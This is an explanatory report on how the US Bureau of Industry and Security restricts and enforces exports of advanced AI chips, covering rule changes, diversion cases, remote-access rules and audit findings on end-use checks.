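# How the US Commerce Department Enforces Its Restrictions on AI Chip Exports

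## What are the chip export restrictions and who enforces them?

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues the restrictions, decides who may receive the chips, and investigates customers who pass them on unlawfully. China is the main target. The restrictions date from October 2022, and BIS has changed them every year since.

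The stated reason for the restrictions is military. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models can improve the design and use of all of these. According to BIS, China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. But the same chips also run chatbots and online shops, and inspecting a chip doesn't reveal what its owner will use it for. The restrictions therefore depend heavily on who holds the chip and where, and a buyer can lie about both.

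### How the restrictions have changed

- October 2022: BIS began to require licences for sending advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to China. It also restricted the equipment for making such chips. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave the aim as limiting China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to manufacture them.
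- October 2023: BIS extended the chip controls to a wider group of countries. It also extended them to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, in Macau or in another country under a US arms embargo.
- December 2024: A further rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), revised the controls again and widened their reach over goods made abroad.
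- January to May 2025: In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the plan, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) recounts. During 2025 it also restricted the H20, an Nvidia chip that had until then gone to China without a licence.
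- January 2026: BIS relaxed its policy on the more powerful Nvidia H200 and similar chips. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell them to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers them case by case.
- November 2026: With *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and began to require licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. The same rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

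Morrison Foerster, another law firm, describes the whole sequence in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) as a steady expansion that came "in fits and starts". Because the rules keep changing, an investigator has to establish the date of a shipment before deciding whether it broke one. For example, a sale to a Malaysian company that needed no licence in October 2026 may need one in December. Exporters have also had trouble keeping track. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some asked whether the older requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters still applied outside China. BIS confirmed that it did in May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

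### The law, the regulations and the licence

Commerce gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), codified in the US Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). ECRA directs the president to control trade in sensitive goods, software and technology, and assigns most of the work to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The act sets no limits on chip speed, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets them in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules it issues under the act.

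The EAR define a restricted chip by its performance. The January 2026 policy, for example, covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance measures computing speed, taking into account the precision of the arithmetic. BIS can change these thresholds quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The January 2026 policy took effect the day it was published.

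A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination country, the end user (the party that finally receives and uses the item) and the end use. According to the bureau's guidance for reexporters, a sale may need a licence because of the end user or end use even where the destination alone would not require one. A seller can identify the item from a data sheet and the destination from a shipping label, but it relies largely on the customer for information about the end user and end use, and most smuggling schemes exploit that reliance.

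The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the other departments and then approves the application, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. To get case-by-case review for H200 sales to China, an exporter must show that the sales will not delay chips for American customers, keep its total shipments to China and Macau to no more than half of what it sells for use in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test a sample. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

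BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The report compares this favourably with a 90-day benchmark. ECRA includes a non-binding statement by Congress that decisions should generally take 30 days.

### Why US rules follow a chip abroad

ECRA covers three kinds of transaction, because if US control ended at the border, a smuggler could evade it with a single middleman. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the chip doesn't move. Under the November 2026 rule, the operator of a foreign data centre may need a licence simply because it starts renting enough computing power to Chinese companies.

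ECRA applies to foreign people and companies as well as American ones, so a Malaysian company needs the US government's permission to sell a restricted server to a Chinese company, even if no American takes part in the sale. ECRA also forbids anyone, including freight companies and banks, to buy, store, transport or finance an item if they know that someone has broken the rules with it or is about to.

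Under the foreign direct product rules, the EAR also cover certain goods, including chips, made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Two subsidiaries of the German company Bosch made sensors and automotive software in German plants that relied on such equipment, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. Miller & Chevalier report that the products needed US licences under one of these rules, and that BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. BIS found that Bosch's American export compliance team had been too small to cope with the rule when it appeared in 2020.

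### Diversion: an invented example

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or place, or for a purpose, that the rules or the licence do not allow. An example with four imaginary companies shows how it works.

Alder, in California, designs AI chips. In the spring of 2026 it sells 800 of them to Birch, a server builder in Texas, which puts them into 100 servers. Birch sells the servers to Cedar, a reseller in Malaysia. Cedar signs a statement that it is Malaysian-owned and will run the servers in its own data centre near Kuala Lumpur. On those facts, Birch needs no licence, so it ships the servers. Cedar then repacks them and sends them to Dogwood, an AI company in Shenzhen, which had provided the money from the beginning.

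Birch's shipment to Malaysia was an export. The diversion was Cedar's shipment to China, a reexport that needed a licence Cedar didn't have. Cedar was declared as the end user, but the real end user was Dogwood. Alder sold only to another American company and may never have heard of Cedar or Dogwood. Whether Birch is also in trouble depends on what it knew, or should have noticed, about its customer.

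Cedar could have left the servers in Malaysia and handed them to a local subsidiary of Dogwood. This in-country transfer would also have been unlawful without a licence, because Dogwood has its headquarters in China. Or Cedar could have kept the servers and rented Dogwood access to them over the internet. The legality of this arrangement before November 2026 is disputed. Since November 2026, Birch would need a licence for the original sale to Cedar, which gives BIS a chance to ask who Cedar is before the servers leave Texas.

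Real cases are similar but larger. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. In another case, which the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, the alleged smugglers did much of the disguising inside the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), they are accused of using straw buyers, putting a made-up brand on the chips in American warehouses and declaring them as "adapters". The authorities value the exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more. One defendant has pleaded guilty.

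### Who does what inside BIS

BIS has a licensing side, called Export Administration, and an enforcement side, called Export Enforcement. It does not always write its own rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the text of BIS's November 2026 rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Licensing officers judge the applications, so they see a transaction before it happens and only if somebody applies. In the invented example, they would have seen nothing, because Birch had no reason to apply and Cedar had a strong incentive to avoid applying.

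Special agents of the Office of Export Enforcement investigate suspected violations. They are armed federal officers who can make arrests, carry out search warrants, serve subpoenas, seize goods on their way out of the country and order exporters to bring back goods that left unlawfully. ECRA also lets BIS set up companies as cover for undercover work. On its page *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)*, BIS describes the office as the only federal law enforcement agency that works exclusively on export controls. The office gets its leads from export paperwork, inspections abroad and tips from industry.

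Analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis give the other two groups much of their information about foreign companies. They research the foreign parties to licence applications, trace procurement networks, pass leads to the agents and choose which foreign customers an official should visit. If Birch had applied for a licence, these analysts would have been responsible for finding out who owned Cedar.

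Export control officers make most of those visits, known as end-use checks. They are special agents whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, and while abroad they belong to the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service. An older version of the bureau's page on the *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)* lists eleven such posts, including two in Beijing and one each in Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and Dubai. The number has grown since. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July 2026 that 25 enforcement officials worked overseas and that the whole enforcement unit had 299 positions. Those staff cover every kind of controlled export, including aircraft parts and toxins as well as chips.

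### Where the other agencies come in

BIS shares its cases with larger agencies. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of the Department of Homeland Security that pursues smuggling, investigate export crimes. BIS has placed agents in 15 FBI field offices and one Homeland Security office. US Customs and Border Protection officers at the ports can hold suspicious cargo, and BIS helps train them to recognise it. In the Super Micro case, BIS was one of the lead investigators.

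BIS can fine a company, revoke its licences and bar it from exporting. It can also put a foreign company on a blacklist such as the Entity List, which cuts off the company's lawful access to controlled American goods. BIS agents can gather evidence for both administrative and criminal cases. The bureau's own lawyers bring administrative charges, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. A criminal conviction under ECRA requires proof that the defendant broke the rules wilfully, and an individual can then go to prison for up to 20 years. ECRA's provision on civil penalties has no such requirement.

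Civil and criminal cases often run side by side and can end differently. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted in July 2025 to unlawful exports to a Chinese military university. It pleaded guilty in the criminal case and paid BIS a $95 million penalty in the civil one. The total, including forfeitures, came to $140 million. Bosch paid BIS $36 million, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the company's self-reporting and later cooperation.

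## Which chip transfers break the rules?

BIS can punish a transfer only if a rule forbade it on the day it happened. Chinese companies legally get a good deal of American computing power because they hold a licence or rent chips that stay in another country. The table shows how the rules treated six common cases in early December 2026.

| Transfer | Violation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling restricted chips into China | Yes | Any shipment to China needs a licence, whatever route it takes |
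| Selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad without a licence | Yes | The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Selling to a Chinese company under a licence | No, if everyone keeps to the conditions | BIS has given permission |
| Renting computing power to a Chinese company from a data centre abroad | Above a set amount, if nobody has a licence | A rule of November 2026 covers chips used this way |
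| Passing chips to a new user in the same country | Sometimes | It depends on the country, the new user and what the new user will do with them |
| Continuing to run chips that somebody sold without a licence | Possibly | BIS doesn't currently require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop |

### Selling chips in China

The clearest violation is sending restricted chips to China without a licence, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. A server sent to China through Malaysia needs the same licence as one shipped directly from the US, and falsifying the paperwork is a further offence.

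The same sale is lawful with a licence, even if the Pentagon has put the buyer on its list of companies that allegedly work with the Chinese military, because that list doesn't by itself forbid exports. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish licensing records on such sales. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The chips are Nvidia's and AMD's, but the release doesn't name the models. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the approvals span half a year.

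The committee's total of 879,868 chips counts approvals, not sales, and includes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, wrote instead that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. Not all of the approved chips were for military-linked buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

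It isn't clear how many of the approved chips reached China. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the same committee in July that very few H200s had shipped, although BIS had by then approved roughly $10 billion in licences for them, according to the congressional news service Legis1. Shepardson and Freifeld, covering the hearing for Reuters, reported that Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 and had given Congress a confidential list of applications.

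The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. The committee names no such firm in its release, and a request alone is not a chip transfer. The dispute has since reached the Senate, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is to face questions about the sales, according to AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

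Whether BIS should have approved so many chips is a policy dispute. BIS agents have nothing to investigate in a licensed sale unless somebody lied in the application or broke a condition of the licence.

### Selling to Chinese companies outside China

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the headquarters rule, which took effect on 17 November. It restricts chip sales based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, regardless of the buyer's own address or the number of holding companies in between. The rule prevents Dogwood, the Shenzhen company in the invented example, from avoiding the restrictions by opening an office in Singapore and buying its chips there.

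This headquarters rule became hard to interpret in 2025. It originally had its own paragraph in the EAR. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful grade of chip into a different section, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it didn't say whether the older requirement, now in the same provision, still applied.

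Exporters could read the announcement to mean that BIS had suspended only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, or that it had suspended the whole provision. A sale to Dogwood's Singapore office still needed a licence under the first reading but not under the second. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" and points out that BIS had not formally rescinded anything, so a company could break the rules unintentionally.

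On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance saying that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never applied to sales to companies headquartered in China. It told exporters to keep applying for licences unless an EAR exception applied, and directed them to the procedure for reporting their own violations. On 17 June BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

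If BIS is right, every unlicensed sale of this kind between May 2025 and May 2026 was a violation. A company charged over such a sale would probably argue that BIS's own announcement had misled it. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped during that year.

Critics took the guidance as an admission that Commerce had failed to enforce its controls. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that American firms may have sold "an untold number" of high-end chips to Chinese companies for more than a year. Burnham noted that purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, had surged. That is weak evidence by itself, since the region was also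 building data centres for other customers. Burnham also described the sales as illicit, although he said Commerce had partly suspended the controls. The more fully Commerce had suspended them, the harder it is to call the sales illicit.

Democratic senators Warren and Kim said in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip Loophole* that the administration's failure to update its regulations "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American chips to reach companies headquartered in China. They called for comprehensive guidance and for Lutnick to testify.

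The department maintains that the requirement never lapsed. The text supports this, because the provision was still in the EAR and BIS had promised to ignore only what was new. But the critics have a good practical objection: BIS took a year to state this position, and in that time an exporter that wanted to sell to a Chinese subsidiary could tell itself the sale was legal.

### Keeping chips already bought

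The most disputed part of the May guidance is one sentence near the end. It states that, "until further notice", the guidance doesn't require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise comply with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced chips.

BIS had a reason to include it. The ban on knowingly dealing in unlawfully moved goods also covers using and servicing them. Suppose a data centre in Johor bought servers in late 2025 for a Chinese parent, on the broad reading of the rules. Once the guidance came out, its managers would have known that the sale had needed a licence, and each day they kept the servers running might have counted as a new violation. Engineers who repaired the servers would have faced the same risk.

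The sentence removes much of that risk for now, but it doesn't make the original sale legal, and BIS can withdraw it at any time. The guidance also doesn't define "bona fide." An operator that misread the rules seems to qualify, though one that lied about its ownership to get the chips would have difficulty arguing that it qualifies.

At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, pressed Kessler on the sentence. According to Legis1, the guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is more powerful than the H200, even if the chips had been smuggled. The wording doesn't allow that, because smuggling isn't an activity consistent with the EAR. But it does let Chinese companies keep chips they bought openly during the year of doubt. Burnham wants the department to start cutting off their access to those chips. That would be difficult because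 the chips are in foreign buildings, where BIS has no power to seize them.

### Passing chips to a new user in the same country

The headquarters rule also applies within a single country, so Cedar, the Malaysian reseller in the invented example, would need a licence to transfer its servers to Dogwood's local subsidiary. Cedar would now also need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian bank with no Chinese owner, because the November licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries covers transfers within them as well as shipments to them. Before 19 November 2026, Cedar generally needed no licence for such a sale.

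A seller doesn't need a licence if the buyer has an American headquarters or ultimate parent, as long as the seller reports the transaction. So Cedar could sell to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary. In a country outside the licensing list, such as Japan, a sale between two local companies is usually unrestricted unless the seller knows that the buyer plans a forbidden use or will send the chips on to China.

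These transfers are hard for BIS to notice because the servers don't cross a border and so don't go through customs. Unless Cedar applies for a licence or files a report, BIS may learn of the sale only from a visit or a tip.

### Ordering chips from a factory through a front company

The cases so far involve finished chips, but a Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. Most chip designers own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A foundry knows who placed an order, but not necessarily whom that customer is acting for. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Huawei used an intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC.

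BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries and companies that package chips must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the finished chip is too small to be a powerful AI chip. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, such a chip must contain no high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, and must have fewer than 35 billion transistors if it ships in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029.

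In a letter to Kessler that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July, Warren argued that BIS had accidentally made this rule ineffective. The presumption determines how a foundry classifies a chip, but it doesn't by itself require a licence. The licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied it to restricted chips going almost anywhere. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was restricted and still ship it to an unknown company in Singapore without a licence.

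Kessler had given a partial answer three days earlier, testifying that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate the controls. That is correct, because the headquarters rule applies to front companies as well as open subsidiaries. But a front company hides its parent, and the foundry rule was supposed to protect against that. Under a worldwide licence requirement, BIS would examine the customer before the chips shipped, instead of leaving the foundry to find the hidden owner by itself. Warren complained that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement for foundries.

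Warren also noticed that the file name of the June follow-up guidance originally began with "fdd-faqs", apparently for "foundry due diligence", but the text dealt only with servers and didn't mention foundries. BIS later renamed the file. Warren asked for all the drafts. The original name suggests that somebody at BIS had considered the foundry problem, but it doesn't show what BIS concluded.

The November 2026 rule closes part of the gap. It requires licences for Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries that Warren named, and it gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that faces a licence requirement. But it also formally abolishes the worldwide requirement, so a well-hidden front company in a country outside the list could still place an illegal order without BIS reviewing it first, and BIS would have to discover the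 violation afterwards.

### Renting computing power

For years, Chinese companies could lawfully use chips remotely even when they couldn't lawfully buy them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network isn't subject to the EAR. BIS saw no export because the customer sends in data and gets back results while the chip stays where it is. It reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

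By 2025 the exception had become very large. In an open letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three other signatories cited a report in Barron's that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tencent could not have bought those chips, but the signatories acknowledged that the deal broke no restriction because Tencent didn't own them. They wanted the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had already approved, arguing that ECRA doesn't explicitly allow BIS to regulate remote access.

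The November rule regulates the chips that go into the data centre, not the rental itself. The new section of the EAR, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

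"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the speed measure that BIS uses to define restricted chips. In the invented example, Cedar would exceed that limit by renting all 800 of its chips to Dogwood if each scored above 15,000. Tencent's reported 15,000 chips would exceed it many times over. According to Morrison Foerster's alert on the rule, the count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share their work over a network. A Chinese company that rents a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators may therefore stay below the limit.

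The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after the chips are exported, even if the operator had no part in the export. This closes an obvious loophole, but such violations leave almost no trace outside the data centre's own accounts, because no chip moves and the customer list is private.

An operator that was already serving such customers when the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, because BIS doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a rented chip is ranking videos or training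 a language model.

The legality of older rentals is unsettled. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not stop data centres from giving Chinese companies remote access. But the new rule makes statements about the legality of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If BIS tried to punish an old rental, the operator could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS would have a stronger case if the chips had reached the data centre through a false declaration or an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary.

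### What a seller has to know

Sellers can commit some of these violations without knowing it. If a shipment needs a licence because of its destination, a seller that sends it without one can be liable in a civil case, even if it made an honest mistake. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that BIS can also apply this "strict liability" to sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a seller that never checked who owned its customer can be liable even if it proves that it didn't know.

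Other violations depend on what the seller knew, including violations of the data centre rule and of the ban on dealing in goods that have already moved unlawfully. The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning others.

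Because of the second part of the definition, a seller can't use deliberate ignorance as a defence. If a sales manager tells staff not to ask where the servers are going, an investigator can use that instruction as evidence of knowledge. BIS calls avoiding information in this way "self-blinding" in its advice to exporters, which also lists warning signs, or red flags, that oblige a seller to inquire further. They include a customer whose business doesn't fit the product, a customer who turns down routine installation or training, and a freight company named as the final destination.

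Suppose that Cedar, Birch's customer in the invented example, was three months old, declined installation and wanted the crates delivered to a freight warehouse. Birch might not know that Dogwood existed, but it would have good reason to suspect that Cedar wasn't the real user. If Birch shipped without asking questions, Cedar's signed statement wouldn't protect it. If Cedar had instead shown Birch a working data centre, a lease and a list of plausible customers, all of them fake, Birch would have a much better defence against a charge that depends on knowledge.

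Birch's duties have grown since November 2026. The new rule requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A seller that skips these checks will find it harder to claim later that it could not have known.

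## How does Commerce track exported chips?

Commerce has no system that shows where exported chips are. BIS reconstructs their movements from licence applications, export filings, company records and tips. The companies involved in a sale supply most of this information, and nearly all of it concerns the chips' first journey. If a foreign buyer resells the chips to another foreign company, there may be no US record of the resale.

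### The records one shipment leaves

Suppose Birch, the Texas server builder in the invented example, sells Cedar another 100 servers in December 2026. Birch now needs a licence, so it applies to BIS before shipping. In the application, Birch gives the servers' model, number, value and intended use, and identifies the buyer, any middlemen and the end user, though it got most of this information from Cedar.

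Before the servers leave, Birch or its freight company also submits an export filing to the Automated Export System, a government database. The filing lists the exporter, the foreign recipient, the destination, and the goods' description, value and export control classification. It also includes either a licence or the reason none is needed. For Birch's first shipment, which needed no licence, this filing would have been the only record BIS routinely received. It doesn't show who owns Cedar or where Cedar got the money.

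Smugglers can also lie in the filing. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with using their California company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors allege that the pair classified the chips as low-technology goods and named freight companies as the final recipients. The payments came from firms that weren't on the paperwork, including about $1 million from one company in China. An analyst searching the filings for advanced chips would have missed these shipments.

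Customs officers who hold the cargo can open it and compare it with the filing. This can expose chips disguised as "adapters", but not a correctly labelled server going to a dishonest customer.

Birch must keep its own records of the sale, including contracts, invoices, emails and bank transfers, generally for five years. These records often reveal more than anything the government receives at the border. An email may show that a salesperson knew about Dogwood, and a bank transfer may show that Dogwood paid. BIS can demand the records with an administrative subpoena, which doesn't require a criminal case. According to Morrison Foerster, investigators also order companies to preserve documents, ask to interview key staff and sometimes copy whole devices. But BIS has to suspect something before it knows which records to ask for, and it can enforce a demand far more easily against Birch in Texas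 than against Cedar in Malaysia.

A few rules require reports about what happens to chips after export. For example, the duty to report licence-free sales to American-owned companies in Malaysia and the four other listed countries also applies to foreign resellers. Some companies also report their own violations to BIS, but smugglers file neither kind of report.

### Where the records stop

Cedar now sends the servers to Dogwood in Shenzhen. Cedar needs a US licence to do this, but it makes no US export filing because the servers are leaving Malaysia rather than the United States. It files its customs declaration with the Malaysian authorities. BIS may learn of the shipment if Malaysia shares the declaration, if somebody sends a tip, or if an American official visits Cedar and can't find the servers.

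Sometimes the first journey doesn't require a US filing either. Birch could have its servers assembled in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia, without passing through an American port. The November 2026 rule helps, because Birch would still have to apply for a licence. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The warning gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to share what they know, though the rule doesn't oblige them to.

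In the best-known case, the evidence came from Huawei's finished AI processors. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found a part made by TSMC inside them. By then, Chinese companies had had the chips for months or longer. The House Select Committee on China (2026) told Kessler in an August letter that TSMC had made about $500 million worth of silicon wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which had ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

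### How analysts choose whom to check

Each year BIS gives specialists in its Office of Enforcement Analysis a targeting strategy that prioritizes sensitive goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. The specialists then search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for suspicious customers.

The three kinds of record are more useful when combined. Export filings might show that Cedar received 400 servers in a year. Licence records might show that BIS had refused an application from another company at Cedar's address, and an intelligence report might connect Cedar's director to Dogwood. Cedar could have an innocent explanation for each of these, but together they would justify a visit.

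Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the shipment's documents from the exporter: the licence with its conditions, the export filing, the bill of lading or airway bill, an invoice or purchase order, and a description or picture of the product. The visiting officer can compare these with what is in the building. BIS doesn't require specialists to get these documents.

### What the auditors found

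The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how specialists make these choices. It covers checks related to Russia and Belarus between October 2021 and September 2023, and did not study AI chips.

BIS carried out 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in those two years, of which 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks. Most didn't say whether they used the targeting strategy, and one wasn't familiar with it. One specialist searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region or recorded why they picked one shipment over another, so nobody can now tell whether they picked the riskiest ones.

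The specialists also had poor tools. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked the results in spreadsheets. BIS's case management system, designed for investigations, couldn't combine data from several sources or produce a list of suspicious shipments. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export databases, so colleagues gave them spreadsheets to read.

The auditors also found that BIS was slow to act on bad results. When an official can't complete a check, the specialist is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list within days, so that licensing staff will look more closely at its next application. BIS did this on time in only 26 of 94 cases. It never listed the company in 15 cases, and one listing took 706 days. BIS blamed the delays on the heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia. Of the 38 checks that found signs of a violation,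 7 had not produced an investigative lead.

The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that supporting documents were missing from the case system for 111 of them, or 71 percent. Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111. The percentage may not hold for all checks, because the sample contained every check with a bad or inconclusive result but only 25 of the 544 good ones.

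The audit also says that officials check less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS fairly objected that most American exports fall outside its authority or pose little risk. It also said that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks had unfavorable results, which it took as proof that the checks worked. That figure combines the 38 checks that found signs of a violation, about 6 percent of the total, with the 94 that officials couldn't complete. It suggests that the specialists were finding doubtful companies, but it can't show how many they missed.

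A 2020 audit had also found that specialists used inconsistent methods, and BIS had promised written procedures. The resulting guides explained how to enter data but not how to choose which shipments to check. In its reply to the 2026 audit, BIS agreed to write a selection method, train staff and introduce systematic warning signs. It said it was already working on automated tools, "pending available funding". It refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage rushed inspections.

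It isn't clear how far these findings apply to AI chips. The same office selects the checks on AI chips, and the audit describes general weaknesses in its software and procedures. But advanced chips are expensive, come from a handful of designers and have their own classifications, so a specialist should find them more easily than the ordinary electronics that Russia buys. This advantage disappears when a smuggler enters a false classification, as ALX Solutions allegedly did.

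### What sellers are expected to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on sellers to notice much of what its own staff can't. On the day it announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The guidance lists 11 warning signs of diversion and seven steps that sellers should take with new customers.

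Several of the warning signs concern the customer's identity:

- It has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- It gives a home address for an order far too large for personal use.
- It shares an address with a company on a US blacklist, or its address turns out to be a law office or a virtual office.
- It won't say where its headquarters or ultimate parent is.

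Other warning signs concern the customer's purchase history. A seller should be wary of a customer that bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or that bought some before then and many more afterwards. The AI industry has grown so fast since 2022 that almost every large customer, honest or not, has one of these two signs. They are therefore a reason to ask questions but very weak evidence of smuggling.

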